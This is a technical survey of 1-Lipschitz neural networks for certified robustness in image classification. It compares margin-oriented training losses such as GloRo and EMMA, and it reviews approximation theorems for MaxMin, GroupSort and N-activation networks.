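Replacing ReLU with a norm-preserving activation therefore matters much more than which norm-preserving activation is used, since switching between them usually changes certified accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The best choice may also depend on the linear layers. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) found that a learnable N-shaped activation had slightly higher certified accuracy than MaxMin at radius 36/255 in seven of nine settings, and both exceptions used skew orthogonal convolutions.

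## Which losses produce large certified margins?

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a correct prediction at a radius of 36/255 only if the margin is at least √2 × 36/255 ≈ 0.20. Bounded layers limit how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes, but the size of the margin depends largely on the training loss. During training, the margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative for a misclassified image.

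If two images with different labels are a distance d apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than d, because a point inside both certified regions would need two labels. Brau and colleagues therefore describe these losses as policies for allocating a fixed margin budget.

### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the true class. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. With two classes and a margin M, the loss equals log(1 + e^(−M)).

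At a margin of 0.7, the loss is about 0.40. An unconstrained network can cut it to 0.0009 by multiplying all its scores by 10. The predictions stay the same, and the certified radii don't grow because the Lipschitz constant also increases tenfold. *Pay attention to your loss* proves that if an unconstrained network's loss approaches zero on training data with more than one label, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. When Béthune and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

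A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its scores in this way. If two images of different classes are 1 apart, their margins add up to at most √2. Their average loss is lowest, at 0.40, when each margin is 0.71. Some 1-Lipschitz function attains the minimum loss, but that function is not always the most accurate classifier.

### Temperature

Dividing the scores by a number t, called the temperature, changes how strongly the loss rewards large margins. Multiplying the resulting loss by t keeps the gradients on a similar scale. For two classes, the loss becomes

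t · log(1 + e^(−M/t)),

and a small increase in the margin lowers it at a rate of 1/(1 + e^(M/t)). This rate is the pull on the margin.

At a margin of 0.7, the pull is about 0.33 when t = 1 and about 0.0009 when t = 0.1. An image with this margin already has a certified radius of 0.495 if the network is 1-Lipschitz. Training at t = 1 keeps enlarging the margin, while training at t = 0.1 barely affects it and concentrates on images with smaller margins.

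At very high temperatures, the loss is roughly t · log 2 − M/2, so the pull is close to 1/2 for every image. Training then maximizes the average margin, so gains on many easy images can outweigh an error on a difficult one. Béthune and colleagues showed this with two classes, each with 90% of its points in a large cluster and 10% in a small one. The network fitted the small clusters at low temperatures but treated them as noise at high temperatures. They attribute the view that 1-Lipschitz networks are inaccurate partly to the default setting, t = 1.

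### Offsets and hinges

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* adds the required certificate to the cross-entropy. Tsuzuku and colleagues choose a radius c and add √2 · c · L to every score except that of the true class before applying softmax. This reduces the margin from M to

M − √2 · c · L,

which is positive only if the network classifies the image correctly and certifies it at c.

An unconstrained network can no longer improve a weak certificate by enlarging its scores. If M = 0.7, L = 10 and c = 36/255, the reduced margin is about −1.3. Doubling every score doubles both M and L, so the reduced margin falls to about −2.6 and the loss rises. The network has to increase M relative to L instead. The bound L is part of the loss, so gradient descent can also lower it directly. Estimating L takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch.

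On SVHN, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer wide residual network with this loss. Its clean accuracy was 96.38%, compared with 98.31% for the same network trained with weight decay. Under an attack with perturbations of size 0.5, its accuracy was 55.11%, compared with 20.98% for the other network. More than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, which none of the other training methods achieved. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the improvement both to the larger margins and to the loss's limiting effect on the batch normalization layers.

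The hinge loss is simpler:

max(0, m − M), with m = √2 · L · ε.

The gradient of the hinge loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 1 below the target margin m and 0 above it. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 36/255, m is about 0.2, so only images with margins below 0.2 affect training. The gradient has the same magnitude for a badly misclassified image as for one just short of the target.

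Prach and Lampert combined an offset with a temperature. As Brau and colleagues give it, their loss subtracts m from the true class's score, divides all the scores by t, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies by t. For two classes, this gives

t · log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

As the temperature t approaches zero, this loss becomes the hinge loss, and as t grows, it approaches the loss that maximizes the average margin. The offset therefore sets the target margin, and the temperature sets how quickly the gradient shrinks beyond it. The table shows the gradient with respect to the margin for two classes.

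| Margin | t = 10 | t = 1 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.1, offset 0.2 | Hinge, m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.0009 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0 |

Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy. This fits the table, since a high temperature makes training focus less on difficult images and more on those that are already safe.

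### Hinge-regularized optimal transport

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, added a constant pull to the hinge loss. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1 and a single 1-Lipschitz score f(x), the loss is

−y · f(x) + α · max(0, m − y · f(x)).

Training on the first term alone maximizes the difference between the average scores of the two classes. The largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance between the classes, which is why the loss has "optimal transport" in its name. This term enlarges certificates on average, but Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier's error can come arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap.

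An example on the number line shows why. Suppose half of the positive class is at 0 and half at 2, while 40% of the negative class is at 1 and 60% at 3. A zigzag function with the values 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 at 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 1-Lipschitz and classifies every point correctly. The difference between its class averages is 1. The straight line −x has class averages of −1 and −2.2, so its difference is 1.2 and it does better on the first term. But if the classes are equally common, any cutoff on this line misclassifies at least 20% of the points.

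The hinge term corrects this. With m = 0.5, it is zero for the zigzag but positive for every shifted version of the line, so the zigzag has the lower total loss once α exceeds 0.25. Images below the target get a pull of 1 + α, and all others still get a pull of 1.

Béthune and colleagues varied the parameters of this loss, the hinge loss and cross-entropy on small CIFAR-10 networks with 0.4 million parameters. For all three losses, the settings that gave higher robust accuracy gave lower clean accuracy. One therefore can't judge a loss by a single setting, because a gain in certified accuracy may come only from a different choice of target or temperature.

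### GloRo training

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* makes certification part of the classification task through its extra class for "not certified". Leino and colleagues call a network with this class a GloRo Net. In the tighter variant, the score of the extra class is

the maximum, over all rivals i, of F_i(x) + ε · K_ij,

where j is the predicted class and K_ij bounds how fast the gap between the scores of i and j can change.

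Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and every K_ij is √2. For ε = 36/255, the extra class scores 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. This is below the first class's score of 2.1, so the prediction is certified. For ε = 0.5, the extra class has the highest score, 1.4 + 0.71 = 2.11, so the network abstains.

The extra class is never the correct answer during training, so Leino and colleagues append a zero to each one-hot label and apply ordinary cross-entropy to the longer list of scores. In the example with ε = 36/255, softmax gives the three original classes probabilities of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.07, and the extra class 0.27. The loss is 0.82, compared with 0.51 without the extra class. The loss falls if the true class's score rises, the runner-up's score falls or the bounds K_ij shrink. Because large Lipschitz bounds raise the loss, GloRo training needs no constraint on the weight matrices.

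Leino and colleagues also proved that if the network tests every input at radius ε/2, two inputs within ε of each other get the same class unless the network abstains on at least one of them.

A second version, based on an adversarial training loss called TRADES, gave better certified accuracy. Its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, computed without the extra class, plus λ times a measure of how much the extra class changes the predicted probabilities. λ therefore directly sets how much weight training gives to stable predictions relative to correct ones.

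On CIFAR-10, a GloRo Net reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A network with the same layer sizes and ordinary training reached 85.7% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. The GloRo Net also used MaxMin instead of ReLU, which Leino and colleagues found substantially improved its results. Training the GloRo Net took 6.9 seconds per epoch, compared with 1.8 seconds for ordinary training.

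### EMMA

The extra class's score depends on only one rival at a time. In the example above, it is the runner-up's score plus a constant, so the extra class's probability of 0.27 adds to the downward pressure on the runner-up. The total pressure on the runner-up is 0.49, compared with 0.07 on the third class. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) argued that this is inefficient with many classes, because pushing down one rival lets another take its place. In the first 100 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, more than 30% of the images had a different closest rival from one pass to the next. On CIFAR-10, about 10% did.

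Their loss, Efficient Margin Maximization or EMMA, acts on every rival at once. For each rival i of the true class y, it computes the current certified radius against that rival,

κ_i = (F_y − F_i) / K_yi,

limits it to the range from 0 to ε, and adds the result times K_yi to the rival's score. It then applies ordinary cross-entropy. In the example, both rivals are already certified at 36/255, so their scores rise by the full 0.2 to 1.6 and 0.5. The downward pressure is now 0.34 on the runner-up and 0.11 on the third class, a ratio of 3 to 1 instead of almost 7 to 1.

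The added amount depends on how far the image has come:

- If a rival is ahead of the true class, EMMA adds nothing, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy for that pair.
- If the true class leads but its certificate is too small, EMMA raises the rival's score to exactly the true class's score. With two classes, the pull is then 1/2, whatever the margin.
- Once the certificate reaches ε, EMMA adds the fixed amount ε · K_yi, and the pull declines as the margin grows.

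Training treats the limited radius as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise, in the middle case, the rival's raised score would equal F_y by definition, and its original score would drop out of the loss. (Brau and colleagues describe EMMA as concentrating on the closest competitor, but the original formula spreads the pressure over all rivals.)

Hu, Zou and colleagues also tried adding the full ε · K_yi from the start, which is close to Lipschitz-margin training. They report, without giving numbers, that this loss restricted the network more and gave worse results overall. To avoid underfitting, they had to train with a smaller radius or alter the training images less, and the gap between clean and certified accuracy then grew.

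### Certificate regularization and logit annealing

Singla and colleagues, who introduced the Householder activation, also proposed certificate regularization. It subtracts a reward from the cross-entropy,

γ · max(0, M/√2),

which is γ times the certified radius of a correctly classified image in a 1-Lipschitz network. Every such image gets the same additional pull, even if its radius is already far above the target. Misclassified images get only the ordinary cross-entropy.

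Logit annealing, which Lai, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025 together with BRONet, does the reverse. The loss applies an offset and a temperature, computes the true class's probability p, and multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.5 keeps a quarter of its cross-entropy, and one with p = 0.9 keeps 1%. Brau and colleagues explain that this stops training from using capacity on safely certified images and leaves it for the rest.

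### Changing only the loss

Hu, Zou and colleagues compared EMMA with the TRADES version of GloRo on an ordinary convolutional network and on LiResNet. LiResNet's residual blocks have the form x + Conv(x), which is linear, so the program can compute their norms without the usual loose bound for residual blocks. The table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255, both as percentages.

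| Dataset and network | TRADES, clean | TRADES, certified | EMMA, clean | EMMA, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 71.7 | 58.8 | 72.5 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10, LiResNet | 79.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 53.4 | 34.0 | 50.6 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-100, LiResNet | 57.8 | 37.3 | 54.2 | 37.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, convolutional | 42.2 | 26.6 | 40.0 | 27.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LiResNet | 45.8 | 28.8 | 43.6 | 30.0 |

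EMMA raised certified accuracy in all six cases, by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. The gains were larger with 100 or 200 classes than with 10, as expected from the argument about changing rivals. But clean accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the datasets with 100 or 200 classes, so part of the gain may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness, which a larger λ in the TRADES loss might also have done. On CIFAR-10, the architecture mattered much more than the loss. LiResNet's certified accuracy was about 7 points higher than the convolutional network's with either loss.

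The evidence for certificate regularization is less direct. Without it, a 20-layer network with skew orthogonal convolutions and Householder activations certified 61.76% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255. Hu, Zou and colleagues list 63.0% for the same design with certificate regularization, a gain of about 1.2 points if nothing else changed.

### Choosing the training radius

The radius in the loss can differ from the radius used to measure certified accuracy. Hu, Zou and colleagues start at a tenth of the test radius, raise it steadily to twice the test radius by the middle of training, and keep it there. A network tested at 36/255 therefore spends the second half of training at 72/255. The larger radius gives training images larger margins than they need, which probably helps because test images tend to have smaller margins.

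A larger training radius improves certificates at large distances but makes the training requirement impossible to meet for more images. If the radius exceeds half the distance between two images with different labels, the network cannot certify both images at that radius. In the SVHN experiments, Tsuzuku and colleagues raised the median certified radius from above 0.029 to above 0.08 by setting c = 0.1 and changing some of the network's layers, but clean accuracy dropped from 96% to 86%.

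On MNIST, Leino and colleagues reached 99.0% clean and 95.7% certified accuracy when they trained and tested at radius 0.3. At radius 1.58, a larger network reached 97.0% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy. Clean accuracy, which fell by only 2 points, is the fairer comparison because certifying at 1.58 is much harder than at 0.3.

Training for large certified margins appears to lower accuracy more when there are more classes. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained LiResNets for a radius of 1 on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes. Between the smallest subset and the full dataset, both clean and certified accuracy fell by about 30%, while the clean accuracy of a normally trained network fell by about 10%. They suggest that the network has to keep a gap of 2ε between every pair of classes, and that more classes make it harder to place all these gaps where there are no images.

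## Which functions can a 1-Lipschitz network represent?

Networks built from norm-bounded layers are guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz, but not to represent every 1-Lipschitz function. For example, networks that output only constants are 1-Lipschitz but cannot classify anything. A class of networks is a universal approximator if, for every 1-Lipschitz function h on a closed and bounded set of inputs and every tolerance ε, it contains a network that stays within ε of h at every input. Most of the theory covers functions with a single output, such as the score of a two-class classifier.

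Limiting only the Lipschitz constant of the whole network does not reduce expressive power. Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues showed in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) that ReLU networks whose true Lipschitz constant is at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. But computing the true constant is NP-hard, so checking whether a large network meets this limit is impractical. Practical designs bound each layer instead, and any loss of expressive power comes from these per-layer bounds.

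### The restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem

The classical Stone–Weierstrass theorem gives conditions under which a set of functions can approximate every continuous function. Anil and colleagues proved a version for 1-Lipschitz functions. It applies to a set of 1-Lipschitz functions that meets two conditions:

- **Closure under maximum and minimum.** If f and g belong to the set, so do the functions max(f(x), g(x)) and min(f(x), g(x)).
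- **Matching any two compatible values.** For any two different inputs x and y, and any numbers a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, the set contains a function with f(x) = a and f(y) = b.

Such a set can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

To see why, let h be the target and choose points x₁, …, x_N so that every input lies within ε/2 of one of them. Because h is 1-Lipschitz, the second condition provides, for each pair i and j, a function f_ij that equals h at both x_i and x_j. Both f_ij and h change by at most the distance the input moves, so their difference changes by at most twice that distance. Therefore, f_ij exceeds h by at most ε within ε/2 of x_j.

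For each i, let g_i be the minimum of f_ij over all j. Every input is within ε/2 of some x_j, so g_i never exceeds h by more than ε. Since g_i equals h at x_i, it is at least h − ε within ε/2 of x_i. The maximum of g₁, …, g_N is therefore within ε of h everywhere.

### Which norms the GroupSort theorem constrains

Anil and colleagues used this result to prove that a class of MaxMin networks is universal. For Euclidean inputs, each row of the first weight matrix in these networks has a Euclidean length of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix add up to at most 1. If the input moves by δ, the output of each neuron in the first layer changes by at most δ. Neither MaxMin nor the later layers can increase the largest of these changes, so the network's output also changes by at most δ.

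A single linear layer can match any two compatible values because the slope between them is at most 1. A larger network can compute the maximum of two networks f and g by running them side by side to output the pair (f, g), sorting the pair with MaxMin, and selecting the maximum with a final row (1, 0). A final row (0, 1) selects the minimum instead. This construction adds rows to the matrices but leaves the norm of each row unchanged, so the larger network also satisfies the constraints.

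The construction fails if every matrix must have a spectral norm of at most 1. For example, stacking two copies of the 1 by 1 matrix (1) gives the column (1, 1), whose spectral norm is √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether MaxMin networks with spectral-norm constraints on every layer are universal. In their experiments, they found no function that such networks failed to approximate. The theorem does not cover most designs for Euclidean certificates, because they constrain spectral norms.

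### How large the networks must be

Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, studied the same class as the universality theorem. They proved that its MaxMin networks can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly, because any such function is a maximum of minima of its linear pieces. Take the function

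N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −1/2, −x for −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, and x − 1 for x ≥ 1/2.

The function N(x) = max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1) rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 and rises again. The first layer of the network computes (x + 1, −x, x − 1, x − 1), and MaxMin sorts each pair. The second layer selects the smaller of the first two values and one copy of x − 1. MaxMin sorts these, and the last layer selects the larger. At x = 2, the first layer gives (3, −2, 1, 1), the second gives (−2, 1), and the output is N(2) = 1.

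This network has three weight matrices and six hidden neurons. Tanielian and colleagues proved that a function of one variable with m pieces needs at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 weight matrices and 3m² + m − 1 hidden neurons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For N, these limits are 5 and 29. They also proved that such a function needs at least e · ln(m)/2 neurons. A function with 1,000 pieces therefore requires between 10 and about 3 million neurons.

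With several inputs, the limits also depend on M, the number of regions needed to keep the ranking of the linear pieces constant within each region. The depth is at most ⌈log₂ M⌉ + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 and the size at most 3mM + M − 1. M can be much larger than m, but if each piece covers a convex region, the one-variable limits apply in any dimension.

To approximate an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function of d ≥ 2 inputs between 0 and 1, they need a depth of order d² · log₂(2√d/ε) and a size of order

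(2√d/ε)^(d²).

For two inputs and ε = 0.1, this size is 640,000, up to a constant factor. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the exponent is about 9.4 million. The proof of the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem gives a smaller bound. It combines N² linear functions, where N is the number of points used to cover the inputs. About (√d/ε)^d points are enough, so an exponent of 2d suffices. That exponent is still 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, so neither bound shows that a network of practical size is enough.

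### Three layers are enough with full sorting

The MaxMin construction gets deeper as the number of pieces grows. Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, proved that three weight matrices are enough with FullSort, which sorts a whole layer at once. They measure input distances in the maximum norm, and every weight matrix has a maximum norm of 1.

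They write the function as a minimum of maxima and add a different large offset to each group of linear pieces, so that FullSort keeps each group's values together. For example, N(x) is also min(max(x − 1, −x), x + 1). On the interval from −3 to 3, no piece exceeds 4 in absolute value, so offsets of 10 and 20 keep the two groups apart. At x = 2, the first group's pieces are 1 and −2, and the second group's only piece is 3. Adding the offsets gives 11, 8 and 23, which FullSort sorts into (8, 11, 23). The second layer selects the largest value of each group and removes the offsets, leaving (1, 3). The second FullSort leaves this order unchanged, and the last layer selects the smaller value, 1.

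The depth stays at three, but the layers get wider as the number of pieces grows. (One step of the published proof measures a slope in the wrong norm. Sloping the function only along the coordinate in which the two points differ most repairs it.)

Cohen and colleagues suspect that two layers are not enough. A two-layer FullSort network failed to learn a function of two variables made of three planes, while a three-layer network succeeded. They did not prove that every two-layer network fails, and on MNIST their two-layer networks gave the best certificates for the maximum norm. They saw no sign of overfitting in any experiment and concluded that the main difficulty was training.

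### A function that MaxMin cannot fit under spectral-norm constraints

In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert proved that MaxMin networks cannot represent N on the entire real line if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. MaxMin is an absolute value in rotated coordinates, so proving this for networks that use absolute values is enough.

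Look at the first absolute value that acts on a changing signal. Suppose that its input has slope θ ≠ 0 and is zero at x₀. The inputs x₀ + δ/2 and x₀ − δ/2 then give this neuron the same output. Before the absolute value, the two hidden vectors were at most δ apart, and this neuron contributed θ²δ² to their squared distance. That contribution is now gone, and later layers cannot increase the distance. The network f therefore satisfies

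|f(x₀ + δ/2) − f(x₀ − δ/2)| ≤ √(1 − θ²) · δ.

For N, the difference on the left is δ − 2 once δ is large enough. Dividing it by δ gives a ratio that approaches 1 as δ grows. The network's ratio cannot exceed √(1 − θ²), which is less than 1, so the two functions must differ.

The same argument shows that no such network can stay within any distance less than 1 of N on the whole line. The gap between the two ratios makes the error grow without limit unless the network uses no absolute value. In that case the network computes a straight line, and the best one, f(x) = x, is off by 1.

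Yet the MaxMin network in the previous example represents N exactly. Its first weight matrix is the column (1, −1, 1, 1), in which each row has norm 1 but the whole matrix has spectral norm 2. Whether a network can represent N therefore depends on which norm is bounded as well as on the use of MaxMin.

Prach and Lampert extended the result to Householder activations and to every 1-Lipschitz activation with two linear pieces. They proposed the N-activation, which has three linear pieces with slopes 1, −1 and 1 and learned breakpoints. A single neuron with this activation can represent N.

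The N-activation can also produce other slopes. A network can split a signal into two neurons with weights α and β, where α² + β² = 1, apply the activation to the second neuron only, and recombine them with the same weights. The slope is then α² − β² in the middle piece and 1 outside it. For example, α² = 0.75 and β² = 0.25 give a middle slope of 0.5. Prach and Lampert proved that networks of width 2 can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable in this way. If the slope changes at k points, k + 5 linear layers are enough. The proof does not cover functions of several variables. It also uses absolute values, which are N-activations with one change of slope moved to minus infinity.

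### Bounded inputs and approximation

The impossibility proof requires inputs that are arbitrarily far apart, but pixel values are bounded. On part of the line, two absolute values are enough. The function

| |x + 1/2| − 1 | − 1/2

equals N(x) for every x ≥ −3/2, and all its weights are 1. It goes wrong only further to the left. At x = −3, for example, it gives 1 instead of −2.

Prach and Lampert trained networks on the interval from −3 to 3, using three dense layers, 40 neurons wide, with weights constrained by AOL. After 1,000 passes through 1,000 sampled points, the N-activation network had a low training error, but the MaxMin and absolute-value networks did not. Their higher errors may be due to the network size or the training. The inequality above does not rule out a fit on this interval. For a fold at x₀ = 0 and δ = 6, N changes by 4, so the inequality only requires √(1 − θ²) ≥ 2/3,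 which holds for any θ up to about 0.75.

A class can also be universal without representing every function exactly. For example, networks with piecewise linear activations cannot represent sin x exactly, but they may be able to approximate it to any accuracy. The table below shows what is known about MaxMin networks with one output, where "row norms" refers to the constraints in the universality theorem.

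| Constraint on the weights | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Row norms | Bounded | Can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function |
| Row norms | Unbounded | Can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly |
| Spectral norm at most 1 | Unbounded | Cannot represent N or approximate it to within less than 1 |
| Spectral norm at most 1 | Bounded | Unknown whether the networks are universal |

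In *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions*, Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues (2022) studied networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1. They proved that, on bounded inputs, these networks can represent the same functions whether they use absolute value, GroupSort, Householder or parametric ReLU activations (parametric ReLU learns its slope for negative inputs). The unanswered question in the last row therefore has the same answer for all four.

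### Learned splines

A linear spline is a continuous function made of straight segments. In *Deep Neural Networks with Trainable Activations and Controlled Lipschitz Constant*, Aziznejad, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose activation functions are learned splines, while controlling a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The N-activation is a spline with three segments with fixed slopes.

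Neumayer and colleagues proved that, under the same norm constraint on the weights, no activation that acts on each neuron separately lets networks approximate more functions than 1-Lipschitz splines with three segments. With spectral-norm constraints, these splines are also at least as expressive as GroupSort. These results do not prove universality, since networks with these splines may still be unable to approximate some 1-Lipschitz functions.

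The proof uses extra layers in place of splines with many segments, so Ducotterd and colleagues point out that three segments may not be enough for a network of fixed depth. They start with many segments and let training remove the unnecessary ones, using a penalty on changes in slope that encourages neighbouring segments to merge. They define each activation by its values c₁, c₂, … at points a distance T apart. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |c_{k+1} − c_k|/T, so they keep neighbouring values within T of each other. For N with T = 1/2, the values at −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1 are 0, 1/2, 0, −1/2 and 0. Neighbouring values differ by T, so the constant is 1. The slope does not change at 0, so the two middle segments merge into one.

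A three-segment spline has six adjustable parameters, while an N-activation has two. Prach and Lampert argue that general splines are hard to train, pointing out that Ducotterd and colleagues needed three learning rates and extra loss terms. But N-activations are also sensitive to how they are initialized. In an AOL network on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 60.7% when the activations started out equivalent to MaxMin and 51.2% when they started as the identity. MaxMin reached 60.6%, so initialization affected accuracy far more than the added expressive power did.

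### ReLU in residual networks

In an ordinary network with norm-bounded layers, ReLU allows at most one linear piece with a slope of 1, as Neumayer and colleagues proved. N has two such pieces, and a third with slope −1. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, avoided this limit by using ReLU inside residual blocks of the form

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂².

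Each block is 1-Lipschitz. For two inputs x and y, ReLU multiplies each entry of W(x − y) by a factor between 0 and 1. If D is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the outputs differ by (I − τWᵀDW)(x − y). WᵀDW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so the eigenvalues of I − τWᵀDW lie between −1 and 1.

A single block can compute MaxMin. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, the block adds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to the first number and subtracts it from the second. For the input (1, 5), the ReLU gives 4 and the output is (5, 1). Although ReLU discards part of the signal, adding the result back to the input swaps the two numbers, which preserves the vector's length.

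Murari and colleagues proved two universality theorems for functions with one output. The first allows any width and depth. The network starts with a linear layer that maps the input to a larger hidden vector, continues with residual blocks and ends with a row vector of norm 1. The theorem covers only those networks that happen to be 1-Lipschitz as a whole, which again is hard to check, and it does not bound the norm of the initial layer. Designers usually limit that norm to 1, and the theorem does not show that the resulting networks are universal. Murari and colleagues suggest leaving the initial layer unconstrained and penalizing slopes above 1 at sampled inputs, but the penalty does not guarantee a bound.

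The second theorem uses explicit constraints and a fixed width of d + 3 for d inputs. The hidden vector holds a copy of the input and three working numbers. Linear layers between the blocks compute the target's linear pieces one at a time from the copy, and the blocks compare their values. Two of the working numbers are the values being compared, and the third is the largest minimum found so far. A target with more pieces needs more layers, but the width stays the same.

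The linear layers in this design can increase Euclidean distances, because keeping x while computing a new value from it can stretch a vector by √2. The constraints limit the largest change in any of the four parts of the hidden vector (the input copy and the three working numbers), so the network is still 1-Lipschitz. These constraints are similar to the row-norm constraints in the GroupSort theorem, and like that theorem, this construction leaves open the question about spectral-norm constraints on every layer.

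### Networks with several outputs

Anil and colleagues extended their theorem to several outputs when the maximum norm measures both input and output distances. The argument does not carry over to Euclidean distance, because taking the larger value in each coordinate of two 1-Lipschitz functions can produce a function that is not 1-Lipschitz. For example, (x, 0) and (0, x) give (x, x) for positive x, which has a Lipschitz constant of √2. Cohen and colleagues listed the case of several outputs in Euclidean distance as an open question.

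Murari and colleagues showed that residual networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs in Euclidean distance, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods for high dimensional nonlinear parabolic partial differential equations* (2026) instead uses a separate GroupSort network for each output. If each of n outputs is 1-Lipschitz, the combined function is only guaranteed to have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most √n, or about 3.16 for ten outputs.

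For classification, a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class is enough in principle. Let each class's score be the signed distance to the boundary of its region, which is a 1-Lipschitz function. If an image is a distance r from the nearest other class, its own class has score r and the runner-up has score −r, so the margin is 2r. With separate 1-Lipschitz networks, the certified radius is half the margin, so it equals the full distance r. GroupSort networks with row-norm constraints can approximate each score to within any ε > 0, which reduces the certified radius by at most ε.

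## Does the constraint limit accuracy?

Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that limited expressive power may keep Lipschitz-based methods from reaching high accuracy. Béthune and colleagues disputed this in *Pay attention to your loss*, arguing that a Lipschitz constraint does not rule out any useful classifier. They attributed much of the low accuracy of earlier networks to the loss function. Their argument is much stronger for clean accuracy than for certified accuracy.

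### The rescaling argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An ordinary network g, built from linear layers and activations such as ReLU, has a finite Lipschitz constant L, even if nobody knows its value.
2. The function g/L is therefore 1-Lipschitz.
3. Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which score is highest, so g/L and g make the same prediction for every input. They have the same clean accuracy and the same adversarial examples.
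4. GroupSort networks with row-norm constraints can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, so some norm-bounded network comes as close to g/L as one likes.

The constraint does not rule out any decision boundary that a Lipschitz score function can produce. Béthune and colleagues add that if two classes lie a positive distance apart, some Lipschitz-constrained network classifies every input correctly.

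The first three steps are sound for any network that has a Lipschitz constant (networks with standard attention layers may not). The fourth is weaker because an approximation preserves a prediction only if its error is small compared with the margin, and dividing by a large L makes margins tiny. The theorem also assumes row-norm constraints, but the paper's experiments use orthogonal weight matrices, which need not satisfy those constraints.

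A ReLU network can be rescaled, without approximation, so that every layer has spectral norm 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its own spectral norm, and each layer's offset by the product of the norms up to and including that layer, divides the network's scores by the product of all the norms. This works because ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for every positive c, a property MaxMin shares. Limiting every layer's spectral norm to 1 therefore excludes no decision boundary, but it can reduce margins. If a two-layer network has spectral norms 4 and 5 and a true Lipschitz constant of 8, the rescaling divides its margins by 20, although dividing by 8 would be enough to bring the constant down to 1. The rescaling does not cover orthogonal networks, whose singular values must all equal 1.

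Rescaling also adds no robustness. The ordinary ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined had a margin of 10.2, which fell by about 146 per unit of distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 146/√2 ≈ 103. After rescaling, the margin is at most 0.10, half of what certification at 36/255 requires. The argument therefore doesn't establish that a 1-Lipschitz network can have high certified accuracy, or that training will find a good one.

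### What these networks fit in practice

Béthune and colleagues first tested whether a 1-Lipschitz network can fit a complicated boundary. They trained a MaxMin network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons on the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, an almost fractal curve, at 160,000 grid points. They stopped training once the mean absolute error fell below 1.

They also gave every CIFAR-100 training image a random label, so the network could only memorize. A network with three dense layers classified 99.9% of these images correctly after training with cross-entropy at a temperature of 1/256, and certified 38.2% at a radius of 36/255. With hinge-regularized optimal transport, it classified 99.8% and certified 91%. Accuracy on new images was 1%, which is chance. The constraint did not prevent memorization, and the share of images certified depended mostly on the loss.

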